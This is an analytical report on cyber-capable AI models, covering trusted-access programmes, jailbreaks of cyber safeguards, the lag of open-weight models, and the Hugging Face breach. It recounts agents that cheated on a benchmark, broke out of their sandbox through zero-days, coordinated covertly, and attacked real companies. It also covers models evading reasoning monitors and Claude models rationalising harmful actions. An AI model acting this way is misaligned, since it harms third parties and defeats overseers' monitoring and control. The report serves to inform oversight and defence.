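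Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Once approved, organisations must turn on the looser safeguards for particular employees or projects. On most of the newer models, users must also enable them for each request, so approved specialists keep the standard safeguards during ordinary work.

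Members promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI monitors their use and keeps some safeguards on even at the highest access level. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it might limit access where it could see little of what users were doing, which applies to customers whose data it does not store and those who reach its models through another company's platform.

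OpenAI has since added controls to its strongest models. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's developer service must connect from approved network addresses. But in its main announcements of the programme, from February to August, OpenAI did not say how many verified users it caught misusing their access or how long that took. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge how well the monitoring works.

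### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of its specialised models, on April 14, after training it to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even after an update in June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities (85.6 percent compared with 81.8 percent), according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

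In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users looser safeguards on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised Cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and reported how often four arrangements answered sensitive requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing login checks and raising an ordinary user's privileges.

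| Model and access | Sensitive requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its refusal training in place. The share of requests answered rose by only half a percentage point, so refusal training alone stopped nearly all of them. OpenAI chose these requests from the most sensitive part of security work, while Blue is meant for tasks such as reviewing code and investigating attacks, so the result doesn't measure how useful Blue is for its intended work. The test also measured how often a model answers, not how well it resists a jailbreak.

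The rise from 57.3 to 95 percent was a response to researchers' complaints that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests. It also shows how much OpenAI now relies on the approval process. In one published example, a user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and reads its browser's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Investigators may need such a tool, but a thief can use saved cookies to enter the owner's accounts. The request is hard to distinguish from the credential theft that OpenAI had said in May its safeguards would continue to block.

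GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits on *ExploitGym*, but Sol did better on *ExploitBench* under the standard limits. Sol also did better on an internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote less detailed reports.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on GPT-6 Astra, on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's results, in which the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol built working exploits for 166 using the same research tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high in severity. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on its own scale, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

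GPT-6 Cyber also did better on *ExploitGym*, scoring 48.5 percent to GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1 percent, according to Bot Mutiny. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, had already scored 42.4 percent in OpenAI's tests. The public model therefore has most of the restricted model's skill at this task, and its safeguards have to keep attackers from using that skill.

The rules in force in December 2026, as OpenAI sets them out, are stricter for newer models:

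| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

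### What an identity check cannot establish

Verifying an applicant's identity does not establish what they will do with an exploit. A security tester with a valid passport and an honest employer may still attack a former client, and the request for that exploit will look the same as an earlier one for authorised work.

Verification makes such an attack riskier for the attacker. OpenAI knows whose account was used to write the exploit and can give investigators a name, which should deter people who live where the police might act on it. It deters someone working for a hostile government much less. They could also join a real security company and be covered by the company's approval.

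Attackers also have reason to steal accounts. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 5 percent with 50 accounts and about 95 percent with 3,000. These numbers are invented, but an attacker does become more likely to get in with a defender's account as OpenAI admits more defenders.

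This helps explain why OpenAI requires physical keys from individuals and gives GPT-6 Cyber to few organisations. A physical key stops a thief who has only a stolen password, but not an owner who lends out the account, and it may not help if an attacker already controls the owner's computer. API keys, which criminals stole from Anthropic's customers, need separate protection. Because GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses, an outsider with a stolen API key would also have to send requests through the victim's network.

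OpenAI has less control over access through partners. Since August, companies including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike have been able to build the models into security products and services for their own clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The partners can reach many more defenders than OpenAI could vet itself, but they have to notice when a client misuses the service.

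Anyone who can bypass the public model's safeguards also doesn't need verification. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in about six hours. OpenAI responded with several updates, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Since GPT-5.5-Cyber was barely more capable than GPT-5.5, an attacker with such a jailbreak would have gained nearly everything OpenAI was reserving for verified users.

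OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions, and that it tests the model against jailbreaks found earlier. This is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own testing. A safeguard failure would also be more serious now than in May, because Astra is far better at writing exploits.

### Small defenders

In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria such as identity verification. Its current criteria leave more room for judgment, because OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. A well-known security company can more easily show that it would do this than a volunteer who maintains one obscure library.

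OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 initial participants. Eight were financial firms such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. Banks are a sensible place to begin because attackers target them constantly and they have staff who can act on what a model finds. But a small hospital or a lone maintainer has the same vulnerabilities and fewer people to fix them.

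To help with the cost, OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits in February and now offers $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The credits pay for using a model but don't change what the user may ask it to do. A volunteer approved for Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and cannot apply for Red. Anthropic likewise reserves exploit development for organisations.

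### How OpenAI's own models breached Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

OpenAI had been running several models on *ExploitGym* to measure their hacking skills. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a server inside OpenAI's network. They reached the internet by exploiting zero-days in that server.

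Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned the software server into a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

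Most of the agents already had the secret that a successful exploit was supposed to reveal. Some had learned from the benchmark's published paper and code that its grader also checks whether a model used the intended vulnerability, and they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

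The intrusion began on Saturday, July 11. The agents used login details that people had accidentally exposed online and zero-days in Hugging Face's software, and ran commands on dozens of its servers. They obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Some agents recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join in, but others carried on. The agents also resumed attacking OpenAI and gained full control of one of its research clusters.

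The breach shows what capable models can do without the usual restrictions, although it was not a case of N-day exploitation.

### Which safeguards were off, and what changed

OpenAI ran the test on models that refused less than usual, without the classifiers that block high-risk requests from customers. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the most the models could do, as Anthropic did in its patch study. The evaluation also lacked ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and the system that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI had monitors that check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

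OpenAI later tested some of these protections and found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during *ExploitGym* more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The finding about monitors may reflect hindsight, since OpenAI improved them during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident.

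An earlier alert might not have been enough. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the next problem did not understand its significance. When heavy agent activity brought down the software server on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. By July 8, the agents had restored their internet access and message board. A security alert led OpenAI to the activity on July 19, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

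OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now separates risky tests more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also requires that the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also hired outside security specialists. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour.

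These changes matter because Trusted Access restricts only customers, so none of its rules applied to OpenAI's own test. The staff had legitimate reasons for running the evaluation and had not asked for an attack on anyone, so even a perfect check of identity and intent would have approved them. Developers also tend to test their strongest models before release, with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. During such tests, isolation and monitoring have to prevent the attacks that refusals and classifiers are meant to block elsewhere.

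OpenAI had another containment failure that summer. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely to break security rules, but monitors are still needed to catch the cases when it does.

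### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to analyse the attack's log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

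Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the attack, work out which login details the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates it would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the attack data and stolen login details inside the company.

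Trusted access might have solved part of this problem. Daybreak Blue, introduced a month later, covers investigating attacks, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the breach. But a company under attack cannot wait for a provider to review its application. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. Defenders who prefer a hosted model should also get approval in advance, though they would still have to send sensitive data to an outside company.

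The episode became an argument for open-weight models, although Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated, arguing that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot.

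Hugging Face has an interest in the dispute because sharing open-weight models is central to its business. Its experience is still good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders when they have the least time. It is weaker evidence that releasing open-weight models helps defenders overall, since few victims have Hugging Face's engineers and computers. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, so an attacker could have used the model just as freely.

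### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records. On July 30, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth, from January. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude did not have to break out of its test environment to reach the internet. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected, although Claude had been told they were not.

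In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site that supplies code to most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped after identifying them as real.

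Anthropic at first described these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the real-world setting clearer, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

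Anthropic's safeguards for customers would probably have prevented much of this. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed. But a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's repeated, mistaken statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has since set security requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

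## GLM-5.3: a capable model released for download

GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach, came out on June 16, 2026. British and American government testers found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The Beijing company Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, published the weights of a successor, GLM-5.3, around the end of August. The new model wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided to withhold from the public less than five months earlier.

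The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions can keep any particular ability from attackers.

### Measuring the lag

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and several earlier closed models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering a compiled program or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty.

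AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One network has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also have no defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they would do against a well-protected company.

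AISI's estimate of four to seven months thus combines a shorter lag on single skills with a longer lag on whole attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model Madhavapeddy used to write his exploit, did not get as far but cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

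*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also put the model's hacking ability at the level of Opus 4.6. CAISI is the Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5's safeguards. On *ExploitBench*, which measures how far a model gets from a browser flaw to a full exploit, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 percent of the steps, Opus 4.8 completed 38.1 percent, and Mythos Preview completed 57.2 percent. So in July, open-weight models had not yet matched the jump that closed models made in April, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon they would.

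### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines the results of many hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

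Epoch AI's estimate is longer because Epoch AI counted to mid-October, when it published the comparison, whereas AISI counted to the open-weight model's release. If Epoch AI had counted to the end of August, the same scores would have given a lag of roughly four to six months. The longer estimate therefore does not mean that Z.ai had fallen further behind since GLM-5.2.

If open-weight models' lag behind closed models is counted up to the present day, it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it matched had changed.

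Raschka measured general ability, but a model's rank in general ability doesn't reliably predict its hacking skill. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag in general ability in 2026 is four months, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. The choice of tests can apparently change an estimate by a couple of months in either direction.

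In the comparison, Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had access to Mythos Preview from April, when it was closed to everyone else, so a comparison limited to public models would understate the partners' head start.

Moonshot's two models show how fast downloadable models have improved. In a joint preliminary assessment in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 *ExploitBench* flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the successor did about as well as Mythos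 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 9, a little under five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
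| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months, counted to October |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Almost 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Even with a stable gap, attackers' options improve as fast as the closed models do, but with a delay of some months.

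### The announcement of August 14

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its hacking scores, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. On CyberGym, where a model has to find a flaw and prove it is real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly more than the 83.8 percent Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on *ExploitBench* compared with 78 percent. In a timed test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 gained more from the extra time, which fits AISI's observation that GLM-5.2 fell behind on long attacks.

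Z.ai's scores look roughly right, although the company had an obvious interest in high ones. Its figure for GLM-5.2 on *ExploitBench* was 24.4 percent, three points above CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). A score of 54.4 percent would place GLM-5.3 just below the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

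Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2 rather than building a larger one. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The practice tasks were longer and more varied than before, and some rewarded finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at building exploits grew more than Z.ai had intended.

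Further training alone therefore more than doubled the exploit score of a model that people could already download. Few attackers could do the same, because Z.ai needed many practice environments and the computers to run them. A well-funded state group might manage it, however, and tests of the released model would not show how capable the group's version had become.

### What a delay of two weeks could achieve

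Z.ai postponed the release of the weights by about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Before the release, only selected partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai also planned a trusted-access programme that would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

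Z.ai described three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training. Only refusal training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring, like trusted access, restrict only customers of Z.ai's own service, so they don't affect anyone who runs the model elsewhere. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

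The partners could use the two weeks to look for flaws in their own software, much as Glasswing's partners had done with Mythos Preview. Two weeks is very short for this, because maintainers took that long on average to patch the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. A fix for a flaw reported on the first day would typically have been ready just as the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for almost five months before GLM-5.3 became available to everyone.

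The delay could have been more useful if Z.ai had spent it building refusals that were hard to bypass, or had withheld the weights because of the test results. Z.ai announced an approximate release date along with the delay, so a bad result was unlikely to change its decision to release the model.

Z.ai defended the release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, without depending on a few closed providers. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 rated high or critical. The argument has some merit, because few small defenders can get the strongest versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But unlike those companies' programmes, the release gave attackers the same model at the same time as defenders.

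### How GLM-5.3 performed in outside tests

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic published a more detailed test, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), in which GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were about 12 and 14 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

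Anthropic's result agrees closely with Z.ai's own *ExploitBench* score and with Epoch AI's index, where only five points separate GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to portray downloadable models as dangerous, but it also had a reason to prefer a weaker result for GLM-5.3, since it had presented Mythos Preview's abilities as exceptional.

GLM-5.3 has a lighter version, Flash, with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. Anthropic found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a French news summary. One cheap success is weak evidence of the usual cost. In a test by Epoch AI's Lee, described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), the full model's exploits for Firefox vulnerabilities with unreleased fixes cost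 roughly $1,000 each.

In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved from one application to internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting the target's data.

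Irregular first saw closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's release. This suggests that open-weight models are further behind closed models in running a whole attack than in writing an exploit. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

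Some of GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws came from memory. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs the researchers examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when they told it not to. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory.

This makes the model look better at finding zero-days than it is. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing the change, but for a real zero-day no correct version exists to remember. The objection is much weaker for N-days, because the published fix gives every attacker both the flawed and the corrected code.

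### How much the refusals helped

Tests of GLM-5.2 had already shown the limits of Z.ai's refusal training. CAISI sent the model 30 single-turn requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks from *ExploitBench*, each up to 300 turns long. Its refusals seem to have depended on the user stating a malicious purpose, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

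GLM-5.3 was no more reluctant, even though Z.ai had set aside two weeks to strengthen it. When Irregular tested the released weights unmodified, the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison probably favours Anthropic, which knows its own safeguards well and has had the chance to train against simple attacks. It is also weak evidence of how well Claude would resist more sophisticated ones.

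Even much better refusals would have given limited protection, because anyone running the model can remove them. CAISI therefore treats the results of its prompt-only tests as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. Versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals already circulate online, and a hosting platform that takes one down cannot recall copies people have downloaded. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model, but Z.ai did not announce any for GLM-5.3.

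### What a head start protects

Fasano and colleagues argue that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start that GLM-5.3 has now ended. An example shows which users a head start can protect.

Suppose a software maker's fixes become public 20 days before users can install them, and a capable agent needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit. While only closed models can do this and their safeguards hold, attackers have to work without them. If that takes more than 20 days, as it commonly did for human specialists, users who install the release immediately are safe. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, every new fix leaves users exposed for 18 days.

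Defenders can use the head start to search for old flaws and repair them. If users have installed the repairs by the time the weights come out, attackers gain nothing from those flaws. If a fix is published ten days before the weights, users still have to wait another ten days for it. Attackers need two of those days to exploit the flaw, so users are exposed for eight. If a fix is published after the weights, users are exposed for the full 18 days, whether the head start lasted five months or five years. The head start therefore protects users from new flaws only if the maker has shortened the 20-day wait in the meantime.

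The number of flaws matters as well as the wait. If a maker publishes *n* fixes a month, each fix waits *d* days for release, and an exploit takes *e* days, then the average number of fixes that attackers can exploit at any moment is:

*n*(*d* − *e*) / 30

This holds as long as *d* is greater than *e*. With ten fixes a month and the numbers above, attackers have six usable flaws at any time. If AI tools double the rate at which the maker finds and fixes flaws, attackers have 12. To get back to six, the maker would have to cut the wait from 20 days to 11. So if defenders use a head start only to find and fix more flaws, they can leave users more exposed to N-day attacks, although they also remove flaws that attackers might have found themselves.

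Some software makers used the time to release fixes faster. Mozilla releases Firefox roughly weekly, so a fix waits about three and a half days on average before it reaches users. If an exploit took two days to build, users would be exposed for only about a day and a half before the release. This benefit shrinks as exploits get faster, and Mythos Preview already needed far less than two days. Users who put off installing the release are exposed for longer.

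### Whether restriction is still worth attempting

A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing public and private systems than into mandatory guardrails and export bans.

The measured lag supports the first half of this argument, since open-weight models have recently taken no more than about half a year to match whatever Anthropic or OpenAI withholds. Running such a model on a desktop computer is further off. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights alone would fill about 753 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker has to own or rent specialised servers. States and successful criminal groups can do that, but many amateurs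 still can't use the full model except through a hosted copy.

The second half of the argument is weaker. Better defences take time to install, and restricting the strongest models is one of the few ways to gain that time. Governments can do both, and the example above suggests that each is less useful without the other.

People disagreed from the start about how much harm GLM-5.3 would do. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with Z.ai. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took the opposite view. In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked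 in April.

A month without visible disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only weak evidence that attackers were not using the model. When attackers run GLM-5.3 on their own servers, no provider has records like those that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, and victims can rarely tell from an intrusion whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on October 30, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures. He largely stands by his earlier view but admits he is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" understates the expensive changes the software industry will have to make. He still expects harm to require several things to go wrong together. Someone using a browser exploit, for instance, also has to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

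## Attempts to build lasting safeguards into downloadable models

To last in a downloaded model, a safeguard must be part of the weights and survive further training by people who want to remove it. Such training removes ordinary refusal behavior, as it did with GLM-5.3. Researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models and to make safeguards hard to undo. Some developers also test what an attacker could turn a model into before they release it.

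Most of this work concerns biological weapons, and it may not carry over to exploiting software.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best evidence that a safeguard can survive retraining comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen", and about 92 percent of the documents passed. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a milder one used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the data for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

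The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless biology that served as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They had to drop many of the original multiple-choice questions because a model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers. When the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

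O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text. The training took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

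Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), that model had only 1.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of GLM-5.3's size.

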